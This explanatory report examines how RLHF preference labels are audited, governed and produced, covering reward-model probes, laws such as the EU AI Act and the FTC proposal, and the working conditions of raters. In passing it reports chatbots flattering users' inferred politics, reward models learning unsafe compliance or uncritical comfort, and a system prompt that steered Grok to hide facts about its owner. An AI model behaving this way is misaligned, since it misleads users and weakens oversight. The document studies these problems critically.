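*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the answers differ before using the labels. The method converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data down into a few simple components, represents the difference using 32 features, of which about four apply to any one comparison. A language model reads examples of each feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the method uses the labels to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

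Keeping these stages separate shows what a dataset could have measured as well as what it did measure. If both answers to every question about abortion refuse to discuss it, no rater can record a preference for discussion. Raters for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, had the same instructions to start conversations about values. But PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, which differed mostly in tone and in whether they would answer at all. Community Alignment asked one model for answers with diverse values, and its answers differed in content. An owner can therefore limit which preferences raters can express by choosing the answers they see, and an auditor can check for this before labelling starts.

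The labels gave very different pictures of what people want. The figures below are changes in an answer's predicted win rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Raised the win rate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early data) | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question, +7 | Uncertainty or deflection, −14; going along with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
| LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena) | Headings, lists and bold text, +19 | Refusing a request, −31 |
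| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone, +9 | Declining to give an opinion on controversial topics, −14 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset, +17 | Emphasis on sustainability, −34 |

The HH-RLHF result suggests that raters didn't always follow the scheme. Anthropic asked them for the more helpful and honest answer, yet they tended to mark down uncertainty, which is sometimes the honest response. The sustainability result shows why an auditor has to read examples before drawing conclusions. About three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The answers had mostly brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant to the question, but a reward model could still learn to penalise the subject everywhere.

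Movva and colleagues tested how well the features predicted raters' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.67, against 0.77 for a reward model trained on the full text. They also checked the features against reasons that some Community Alignment raters had written down, which the method never saw. Of those reasons, 60% matched at least one feature that applied to the comparison, while 33% matched randomly chosen features that did not apply.

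In the most convincing check, the team reversed up to 1,000 labels on the LMArena comparisons in which users had most clearly preferred unsafe content to a refusal. Retraining a reward model on the altered data raised its score on a safety test from 9% to 46%, where guessing would score 25%. Its scores on other abilities did not measurably change. The method had therefore found the labels that were making the model unsafe.

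Reversing a label also replaces the voter's judgement with the auditor's. When the team applied the same correction to LMArena's public ranking of chatbots, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. This is reasonable if the ranking is supposed to reward safety, but LMArena asked its users which answer they preferred.

The method probably can't show whether raters are missing factual errors, which matters for medical labels. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numbers that represent a text's meaning are unlikely to capture whether it is true. An auditor could use the method to find that raters had stopped rewarding warnings about cold remedies, but probably not that they had stopped noticing wrong doses. To look for drift, the auditor could run it separately on January's labels and June's. The chatbot's answers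 would also have changed between those dates, so the auditor would need to check any difference in the results against an anchor set.

#### Auditing with a fixed list of values

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew seven categories of values from journals in philosophy, ethics and the study of science instead of deriving them from the data. The categories include "wisdom and knowledge", "duty and accountability" and "justice and human and animal rights". Five researchers assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF. On a trial batch of 200, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa. The team trained a classifier on these labels, ran it on three complete datasets, checked 500 of its results by hand and found 84% of them correct.

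"Information seeking" made up 37% of the hand-labelled conversations, and "justice and rights" made up 3%. In the data for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using the web, the classifier put 78% under "wisdom and knowledge" and 0.04% under "justice and rights". Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets underrepresent social and civic values, and they worry about using models trained on them in medicine or law enforcement.

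The figures are better evidence of what the conversations were about than of what raters valued. In HH-RLHF, the classifier put 33.84% of the chosen versions and 33.71% of the rejected ones under wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% of both under justice and rights. These shares should differ if the categories captured what raters were rewarding. The classifier may also often stop before it reaches the text that raters were comparing, because it reads only the first 128 word fragments and the two versions of a conversation are identical up to the final answer.

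Counting subjects is still useful, since an owner that plans to use its labels for a legal chatbot should know that almost none of them concern rights. The hand-labelling also revealed individual mistakes, such as a chosen answer that complied with a request for ways to make society less beneficial to women.

### Probing the reward model

An auditor who can't see the labels may still be able to send text to the reward model and read the scores. The usual approach is to change one detail that shouldn't affect the score. The auditor might ask the paracetamol question once in standard American English and once in African American English, and have the model score answers A and B each time.

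An auditor has to compare the gap between the scores for A and B, because single scores may not be comparable between prompts. Suppose the gap in A's favour is 0.4 with one wording and 0.1 with the other. The predicted share of raters who prefer A then falls from 60% to 52%. If the same shift appears across hundreds of questions, the reward model is likely to steer the chatbot towards more cautious answers for one group of speakers. An auditor can run the same test with a sentence that gives the user's sex or religion. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of whose opinions reward models reward, cites research on both kinds of probe, covering bias against African American English and the effect of opening phrases.

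Another kind of probe searches for the responses a reward model scores highest. Movva and colleagues describe 2025 work by Christian and others, who asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and searched for the words that scored highest and lowest. Movva and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to realistic questions. One-word answers are also very different from the responses reward models usually train on, so the top word may be a poor guide to how the model scores ordinary advice.

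*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) concludes that tests for political bias pick up a chatbot's tendency to flatter whoever seems to be asking. It put 1,643 political questions from published tests to six chatbots, then repeated 587 of them with different introductions, such as "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" and the same line from a conservative Republican. An auditor who reports a single political score may therefore be reporting an effect of the test's wording, and should ask each question with several introductions and with none.

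Tools for measuring bias also give conflicting results. *BiasGRPO* (2026), which trained its own reward model to penalise social bias, compared bias detectors with the "identity attack" score from PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity tool, on 1,000 texts spread evenly from mild to very toxic. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship, two existing detectors scored 0.09 and −0.14. The paper's own model scored highest, which it takes as evidence that this model measures bias best. But the other detectors may have been built to find a different kind of bias. PerspectiveAPI is also a doubtful standard, since Sap and colleagues found that its scores for anti-Black posts better matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs.

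### Testing for strain on raters

Relabelling would also reveal any change in the raters' state of mind. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and without conditions. The reward model would learn that preference, and the chatbot would offer more comfort and less practical help to people in distress.

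A large workforce wouldn't necessarily hide the effect of strain on raters' choices. If strained raters produce 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall share rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. An evenly split vote becomes 53 to 47, a reward gap of 0.12, and collecting more labels from the same workforce won't shrink it.

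Shared conditions also mean that the labels contain less independent evidence than their number suggests. For raters in groups of n, whose judgements have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who compare chatbot answers, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The formula also applies to an anchor set, and an auditor who treats every rater from one outsourcing firm as independent will be overconfident.

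Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing chatbots' replies rather than raters. The audit would send a model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and ambiguous safety questions, and collect at least five replies to each prompt. Software would measure features such as the number of phrases of unconditional validation, how early the first one appears, and the ratio of validating sentences to sentences that suggest help. A model affected by strained raters should show this validating pattern in replies to distressing prompts but not to neutral ones.

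The team has not yet tested this on any model. The paper's 30 September 2026 version describes a pilot on three stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, but reports no results. The pilot would test only whether the measurements are reliable and can distinguish kinds of prompts. It couldn't connect the pattern to raters, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the model's newly generated comparisons, so any pattern those ratings introduced would have come from an AI judge. The evidence that labelling work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it doesn't show that strain changes which answers raters prefer.

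Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for comforting answers rises with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Only an owner or its intermediary could test this, because the test requires each rater's labels over time and a record of what she was shown. An auditor could also use these records to look for sudden changes in the labels around the dates of new guidelines, new models or new vendor policies, which is useful whatever the cause. If the labels stay stable after the auditor accounts for those events and for the mix of topics, the hypothesis looks weaker.

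### Who audits, and against which scheme

The teams that developed methods for recovering principles all tested them on public datasets, some several years old, such as HH-RLHF from 2022. A developer's current comparisons are usually private, so outsiders can examine the finished chatbot but not the labels behind it. Unless a law or contract requires disclosure, the owner decides who sees the records.

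An owner that chooses and pays its auditor can also influence the result without falsifying anything. Suppose all 52 changed items in the anchor example came from 100 borderline answers. If the owner had supplied a 400-item set with only 25 borderline answers, about 10 would have lost the flag and 3 would have gained it. The statistic would again be 3.77, and the auditor would truthfully report no significant drift. To prevent this, someone other than the owner should draw the anchor set from the full range of answers, and the auditor should set the threshold and publish the plan before seeing any labels.

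An independent auditor still has no neutral definition of bias. Obi and colleagues had to choose seven values, and Movva and colleagues had to decide that LMArena's voters were wrong about refusals. An audit for drift is easier to justify because it can use the owner's earlier definition as the standard, though that definition may have been worse than the new one. Where the two definitions show different trends, as in the invented case of the chatbot that refused too often, an auditor could publish the figures under both. The auditor could also publish the answers that only one definition counts as unsafe, so that patients and pharmacists can judge for themselves whether a missing warning matters.

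## Rules on who may set and change the categories

An audit usually finds a changed definition only after raters have applied it to thousands of answers. Rules on who may change a definition can prevent some changes, or at least require someone to justify them. In the invented case of the chatbot that refused too often, a policy lead narrowed the definition of "unsafe" by answering one question in a chat room, and nobody had to approve or record the change.

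### Controls inside the developer

A developer can start by naming an owner for each label, so that raters know whose ruling counts. Miceli and Schuessler similarly argued that documentation should identify the people and hierarchies behind labels. Anthropic partly does this. *Claude's Constitution* names five authors, with Askell and Carlsmith as lead authors, and credits "several Claude models, and many other contributors". But raters can't learn from a list of authors who can rule on future hard cases.

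The owner can also number each version of the guidelines and store the number with every label, as an auditor would want. Fewer labels then need redoing when a rule changes. Suppose an owner has 100,000 labels, of which one in fifty concerns medicines, and it collected 40,000 of them before it changed its rule on medicines. Version numbers let it find and redo the 800 medical labels made under the old rule, instead of redoing all 2,000 or training on a mixture of labels made under both rules. Each new version should also come with written reasons, like those Anthropic gave in 2022 for its instruction on evasive answers.

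The people who define a label should also be separate from the people whose work is judged on the resulting score. Accountants have an equivalent rule, called segregation of duties, under which the employee who approves payments doesn't also check the accounts. In the earlier example of 40 rulings on "unsafe", the category shrank because managers reviewed only the 20 that made their figures look worse. If a separate reviewer had examined all 40 without knowing how they affected the score, and had reversed half of each kind, 10 of each would have remained. Claude's role complicates this separation because Claude models contributed to the constitution and also rank responses under it.

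Raters also need a way to object to the rules. OpenAI's chat room for InstructGPT let contractors ask about edge cases, but asking what a rule means is different from arguing that it is wrong. Requiring the owner to reply to each objection would create a record of which definitions cause trouble. If 500 raters each objected once a month and each reply took ten minutes, replying would take only about 83 hours a month, or half of one full-time job.

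The evidence for these controls is uneven. Röttger and colleagues showed experimentally that detailed written definitions make labels more consistent, and Anthropic's work on AI judges showed that editing written principles changes a model's behaviour. Separation of duties and the duty to reply have not had comparable tests in labelling, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on experience in other fields.

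### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The best-known public documents are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". When OpenAI first published the Spec in May 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidelines for the researchers and AI trainers who work on RLHF, so the Spec is relevant to labels.

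OpenAI dates and summarises its revisions. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and what relationships with teenagers are appropriate. It also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", removed guidance for older models that don't reason before answering, and made "a few other small changes and copy edits".

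This log is useful, but a clarification can change which answer raters prefer. Suppose a man writes that cold remedies never contain paracetamol and asks how many tablets he can add to one. One answer gives the usual daily limit, and the other corrects his mistake first. Raters might split between the two, but a clear rule on false premises would probably lead them to choose the correction. An auditor can use the date to divide the labels, but can't tell from the note whether OpenAI changed its raters' instructions on the same day or relabelled older comparisons.

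Outsiders can influence OpenAI's Model Spec but can't amend it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier major revision that drew on external feedback and came with early results on how well OpenAI's models followed the document. OpenAI chose which feedback to accept, wrote the rules and reported the results, so the measurement was not independent.

A developer can train a model on a scheme for some time before disclosing it, as Anthropic did with Claude's constitution. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its core values. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the model on this text, and it published the full constitution on 21 January 2026, though the leak may not have caused the publication.

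*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, describes an 84-page document written mainly for Claude, which explains the reasoning behind its values. Anthropic's licence lets anyone copy and alter the text, but an altered copy has no effect on Claude. The law and policy site Lawfare notes that the constitution seems to invite more public review than ordinary system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. It leaves open whether reviewers will get any real authority to amend it.

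Both documents describe how a model should behave, which is only part of what a rater receives. They do not cover how long a rater has for each item, which boundary cases she studied, or what happens when she ticks "cannot judge". The public learned such details about OpenAI's Project Lily only from leaks and contractors.

For AI judges, the published text is closer to the working guidelines because the judge can read it directly. But the text settles some labels much more firmly than others. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the constitution moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, while keeping hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. An outsider can predict the label for an answer that breaks the ban, but the label for the two paracetamol answers could depend on which model is the judge.

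### What the law requires about labels

Developers can withdraw voluntary documents, so some governments have set rules of their own.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires about labelling | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 of the EU's AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Sound labelling practices, stated assumptions about what the data measure, and checks for bias | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
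| China's interim measures on generative AI | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Clear labelling rules, sample checks and training for labellers | In force since August 2023 |
| US procurement guidance | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts | Nothing specific, though agencies may ask about post-training | In force, due to lapse in December 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission proposal | Companies that market AI systems | Nothing specific, though undisclosed aims behind the labels could count as deception | Proposal only |

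Article 10 comes closest to regulating the labelling scheme itself. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must manage their training data properly, including its "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". They must also state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure, and look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act also requires providers to describe their labelling procedures in technical documentation, which regulators can inspect but the public usually can't.

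The duty to state assumptions is valuable because it could make an owner say whether its labels record company policy, facts or public opinion. The article also requires datasets to be as free of errors as possible, which makes sense for a misread X-ray but fits contested labels badly. When people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, neither label need be an error.

Article 10 also doesn't cover most of the labels that shape chatbots. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about tablets, so its preference data mostly fall outside the article unless a company builds the model into a high-risk system. The duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is no record yet of how well they work.

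China's measures apply directly to public chatbots. Companies that use human labellers must write clear, specific and workable rules, check samples of the labels for accuracy and train the labellers. On their own, these are sensible quality controls, but the labelling rules must also comply with the rest of the measures, which require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. The government therefore sets part of the definition of an acceptable answer, and the company writes the detailed guidelines that apply it.

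### The US government as a customer

The United States began with the models its own agencies buy. President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies in AI. Its examples include a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The order applies only to federal purchasing, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private marketplace.

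The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In December, Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, issued detailed guidance on putting the principles into contracts, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). His office oversees federal purchasing. Agencies must include the principles in new contracts for language models and, where practicable, should add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. The guidance encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems but doesn't require them to.

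Agencies must ask each vendor for a policy on acceptable use, documentation such as a model card, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. A general inbox is enough for these reports, and the vendor has no stated duty to reply. Agencies may also ask what the vendor did in post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, to affect factual accuracy. They may request system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations.

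Neither list includes rater guidelines. An agency could perhaps obtain them through its questions about post-training, but a vendor could answer those questions without saying who labelled the data or how. The documents agencies receive describe a model's results much better than they describe the labelling scheme behind them.

Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is strong because a vendor's choice of test can determine the result. One method the guidance mentions is pairing political prompts, such as requests to praise a politician from each party. A vendor can choose pairs that its model handles evenly, and the model's answers may also change with the user's apparent politics.

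Enforcement depends on the contract. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. They have started to issue instructions to their own buyers, including the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (May 2026). Nothing in these documents shows whether the principles have changed any model or made answers more accurate.

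### The proposal to treat hidden aims as deception

The next step would extend to the private market. In December 2025 Trump directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, to explain how that law applies to state rules requiring changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". In response, the commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July as a proposal with no effective date. The FTC (2026) took comments until 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal in early October.

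According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FTC believes that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as they can. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other aim may therefore be deceiving people. Errors caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough if its marketing still gives the opposite impression.

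Labelling is one way to steer answers, so the policy could reach raters' guidelines. A company that secretly told its raters to favour answers that compensate for historical injustice would closely match the FTC's own example. The document with instructions for xAI's tutors to look out for "woke ideology" should raise the same question. Musk had stated his views publicly, and the FTC would have to decide whether he had done so prominently enough to change what Grok's users expected.

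Ordinary caution is harder to classify. The man who asked how many paracetamol tablets he could take didn't ask to be referred to a pharmacist, so a company whose labels favour answer A has put safety, or its own legal protection, above his request. Most users probably expect some caution about medicines, but the proposal includes no method for a label owner to find out how much.

In the proposal, the FTC also argues that federal law may override a state law that would require a company to deceive consumers. Its main example is Colorado's AI Act. Colorado revised that law in May 2026, replacing protections against discrimination with disclosure requirements, according to The New Republic (2026). The FTC maintains that the new version could still make developers liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways, and that developers might alter outputs to avoid liability.

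European law would require a company working in both markets to address discriminatory bias in the data for a high-risk system, and the FTC might ask why the company had changed the outputs. Clear disclosure could satisfy both, provided the FTC accepted a general statement that the system complies with anti-discrimination law. Arnold & Porter say it isn't clear that the FTC would.

### Who decides what counts as ideological

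The case for these measures begins with chatbots' influence. The New Republic, though critical of the FTC, describes voters uploading their ballots to Claude and asking which candidates suit them. It also concedes that the available measurements show a leftward lean. In one study, more than 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' answers to political questions, and Democrats were among those who perceived nearly every major model as leaning left. A company that hid a political aim in its raters' guidelines could affect many such conversations, and users would have no way to notice.

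That study measured how partisan answers seemed to people, which can differ from how accurate the answers were. An answer that refuses to confirm a conspiracy theory may seem partisan to people who believe the theory. The lean may also come from the models' training text rather than from anyone's instructions, in which case there is no hidden objective for the FTC to punish.

The main objection comes from a joint comment by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). The three advocacy groups point out that post-training on human preferences always involves choices, so a company has no untouched, neutral version of a model to return to. A regulator that punishes departures from neutrality must first decide what neutral means, which the groups argue the US Constitution's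 protection of free speech forbids.

The groups are right that no labelling scheme is neutral, but the FTC has a partial answer. It can catch a company lying about its aims without having to define neutrality. The agency weakens that answer by choosing sides in its examples. The proposal warns about companies that pursue "so-called 'equity'", and it builds on an order that lists ideas such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as objectionable. The groups note that a future commission could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines.

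The list also confuses two kinds of correction. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to reduce discrimination as ideological and inaccurate. But correcting a bias can make labels more accurate. If raters label harmless posts in African American English as toxic, telling them to stop removes an error, whereas an instruction to hide accurate crime figures would introduce one. A policy that doesn't separate the two will discourage both.

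Selective enforcement is another risk. The New Republic reports that the FTC's proposal gives only one example of a company tempted to distort its outputs, citing a news story about an Anthropic employee, and mentions Grok only in a footnote about advertising accuracy. Yet xAI once instructed Grok not to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. An audit of labels would have missed this because the change was to a system prompt, but it is a clearer case of hidden steering than the FTC's example. The magazine also reports that Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four companies in July 2025, after their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and suggested that such an answer might be consumer fraud.

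Vague terms can change labels without any enforcement. Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that the FTC hasn't clearly defined "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives". Suppose a company believes an answer is accurate but sees a 5% chance that it will lead to an investigation costing $2 million. The expected cost is $100,000, so spending $20,000 to change the guidelines looks prudent. The company is then in a similar position to the rater who gave the label she expected the owner to want. The real risk is uncertain, partly because the FTC has been relaxing some of its AI enforcement. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* cites the FTC's decision to set aside an earlier order against the company Rytr.

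China's government also names unacceptable ideas and leaves companies to turn them into labels, but its system differs greatly from the US measures. China's rules cover every public chatbot and offer no exemption for companies that disclose their politics. The US order covers only what the government buys, and the three groups accept that it may well be lawful on those terms. The FTC's proposal would cover the whole market, but companies could keep their aims if they stated them prominently, and they could challenge any enforcement in court. The US approach would become more like China's if officials used the proposal mainly against ideas on the order's list.

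A disclosure rule that applied equally to every label owner could avoid much of this. The three groups themselves argue that transparency measures are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. For instance, a rule could require developers to publish their rater guidelines, whatever they contain, with a dated list of changes. People could then criticize both xAI's instructions about "woke ideology" and another company's instructions about stereotypes, and no official would have to decide which were ideological.

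## Protecting the people who do the rating

Raters apply a definition hundreds of times, so they are often the first to notice that it doesn't work. A rule that lets them object achieves little if they can lose their income for objecting.

Suppose a rater earns $435 a week, working 29 hours at $15 an hour. The guidelines treat answer B, which doesn't mention cold remedies, as safe, and she thinks they are wrong. She estimates that if she says so, there is a 5% chance her manager will drop her, and she would then need eight weeks to find similar work. Speaking up therefore has an expected cost of 0.05 × 8 × $435 = $174, and she gains nothing if the definition improves. If the firm had to justify dropping her and the chance fell to 0.5%, the expected cost would be about $17.

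Raters' silence about faults does the most damage on small projects. If each of 20 pharmacists has a 2% chance of reporting a fault, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If each has a 10% chance, that rises to 88%. Among 1,000 raters, a 2% chance would produce about 20 reports, though the project's owner could easily dismiss them as grumbling.

Secrecy adds to the problem. Raters who aren't allowed to discuss their tasks can't find out whether colleagues share their doubts. If they don't know who the client is, they can complain only to the intermediary, which may not want to tell a customer that its instructions are bad.

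### What American raters report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The $15 wage and 29-hour week in the example above are the survey's medians. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

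Only 14% of respondents said that their employer's requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear. Employers had suspended 31% of respondents, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, lost access for three months and regained it only when a manager stepped in.

More than half of the respondents who work to an estimated time per task said that it is often too short to finish the task accurately. One rater described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini, the Google model they were helping to improve, instead of researching it. If they did, Google would be paying for human labels that repeat its own model's errors. By contrast, OpenAI's contractors have lost work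 for secretly using AI.

The survey is better evidence of the kinds of problems raters face than of how common they are. The organisers tested it on union members and circulated it through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Some figures also conflict. The summary puts the share of raters who regularly receive tasks they lack the training for at 87%, but the detailed answers add up to 83%.

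### Intermediaries and their clients

A supplier of data work may have little freedom to improve these conditions. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's March 2026 report for the Dutch research centre SOMO, uses public sources to identify at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. A single client sometimes provides between 14% and 48% of a supplier's revenue. The clients spread their work more widely. Amazon apparently uses 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft apparently use 15 each.

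Appen, one of these suppliers, trained Google's AI model. Its American raters won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after organising with the Alphabet Workers Union. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which provided roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it was moving the work to new suppliers to improve efficiency. Raters elsewhere could reasonably conclude that organising is risky, although the timing doesn't prove that the pay rise caused the decision.

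Silva asked the companies for comment. Amazon pointed to its supply-chain standards, which require safe conditions and respectful treatment. Appen said it now pays everyone at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI said its contributors choose when and how much they work. It called its low score from Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms on labour standards, "overly subjective in key areas". Fairwork has assessed only four of the 30 suppliers, and all four scored below 5 out of 10.

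In April 2026 Sama, an outsourcing firm whose Nairobi staff labelled data for Meta, announced that it would lay off 1,108 people. According to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), Sama said Meta had given formal notice to end a "major engagement" there.

Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a Sama worker under the name Grace. After more than ten years there, she earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, or about $230. In February, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's smart glasses captured intimate recordings. Grace said that Meta emptied the work queues that night. Those in charge then looked for people who might have talked, she said, and warned staff, "if we find you, we are going to deal with you."

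Grace said staff were told that Meta ended the contract because of the newspaper report. Her claim that there was a search for leakers has no other source, and neither company responded to Arends. Sama said publicly that it was supporting the affected staff "with care and respect" and cited its compliance with Kenyan employment law. When Facebook moderators complained earlier, Sama said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental-health support. Meta said its contractors must pay above the industry standard. If Grace is right, Sama's staff learned that one person's disclosure could end everyone's job, which gives them a strong reason to keep one another quiet.

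### Whether better conditions change the labels

Better conditions plausibly improve labels, but the evidence is thin and mostly indirect. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked workers about their conditions but did not examine their labels. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) argues that people who commission data work undermine its quality through their own practices, and calls for changes in how they design and manage tasks. Anthropic's better experience with hourly pay on Upwork than with MTurk is weak evidence, because the platforms also differed in other ways. These sources don't show how labels change when the same raters gain a protection such as the right to object.

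Better protection might not help. Raters with secure jobs might still guess what the owner wants, and some might take less care. Some of the objections they raise will be requests for easier work.

An intermediary could cheaply test whether protecting raters makes them more likely to report problems. It could plant a faulty rule in the guidelines, such as one that counts any answer containing a number as harmful, and give half of 400 raters a written guarantee that reporting a problem won't affect their work. If 5% of the ordinary group and 15% of the protected group reported the rule, the gap would be more than three times its standard error. Paying the raters for two hours each at $15 an hour would cost $12,000. The intermediary should also compare the two groups' labels on ordinary items, to check that the guarantee doesn't make them worse. It would have to keep labels made under the faulty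 rule out of training.

### What each protection would cost

Suppose an intermediary has 200 raters who earn the survey's median pay and work its median hours, so its weekly wage bill is $87,000. The workloads in this table are assumptions, as is the cost of $30 an hour to hear appeals.

| Protection | Assumption | Weekly cost | Share of wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid training and tests | 10 hours a year for each rater | $577 | 0.7% |
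| Reasons for rejected work | 400 rejections, three minutes each | $300 | 0.3% |
| Appeals | 40 appeals, half an hour each | $600 | 0.7% |
| Paid breaks from distressing material | Half an hour a day for every rater | $7,500 | 8.6% |
| Higher pay, for comparison | $1 an hour more | $5,800 | 6.7% |

The procedures that matter most for definitions are cheap. Together the first three rows add less than 2% to the wage bill.

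AWU-CWA and TechEquity propose paid training. In their survey, 26% of respondents received no pay for training and 53% received none for qualification tests. A rater in Ohio said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying. Raters who skip training will rely on their own idea of what a label means. Paying for tests means paying applicants who fail, so a firm would want to keep the tests short.

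The two groups also want clear standards and feedback on rejected work. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's MTurk, said that platforms withhold the reasons for suspensions to avoid helping scammers. That concern is fair, but a platform can tell a worker which rule and which item led to a suspension without revealing how it detects cheating. Raters who are given reasons also learn to predict the views of the scheme's owner, which is useful only if the owner wants them to copy its judgement.

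The same groups say appeals should be independent and quick. The owner could also use them to find problems in its definitions. If 30 of the week's 40 appeals concern one rule, the rule is probably at fault. A former Outlier worker with business expertise described losing marks to a reviewer who had none, and said managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average instead of dealing with an appeal. An intermediary that handles appeals this way saves $600 a week but misses evidence that a rule may be faulty.

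Limits on confidentiality clauses have wider support. Equidem's *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025), based on interviews with more than 200 delivery riders and data workers, recommends that regulators prohibit agreements that silence workers about abuse. Some secrecy is justified, since Project Lily's contractors read real users' conversations. A narrower clause could protect users and unreleased models while letting raters discuss guidelines with colleagues on the same project and report a bad definition to an auditor, though it would increase the risk of leaks to competitors. Clients currently encourage secrecy. Silva points out that Amazon checks whether the staff of vendors in its cloud marketplace sign non-disclosure agreements but doesn't appear to check their working conditions.

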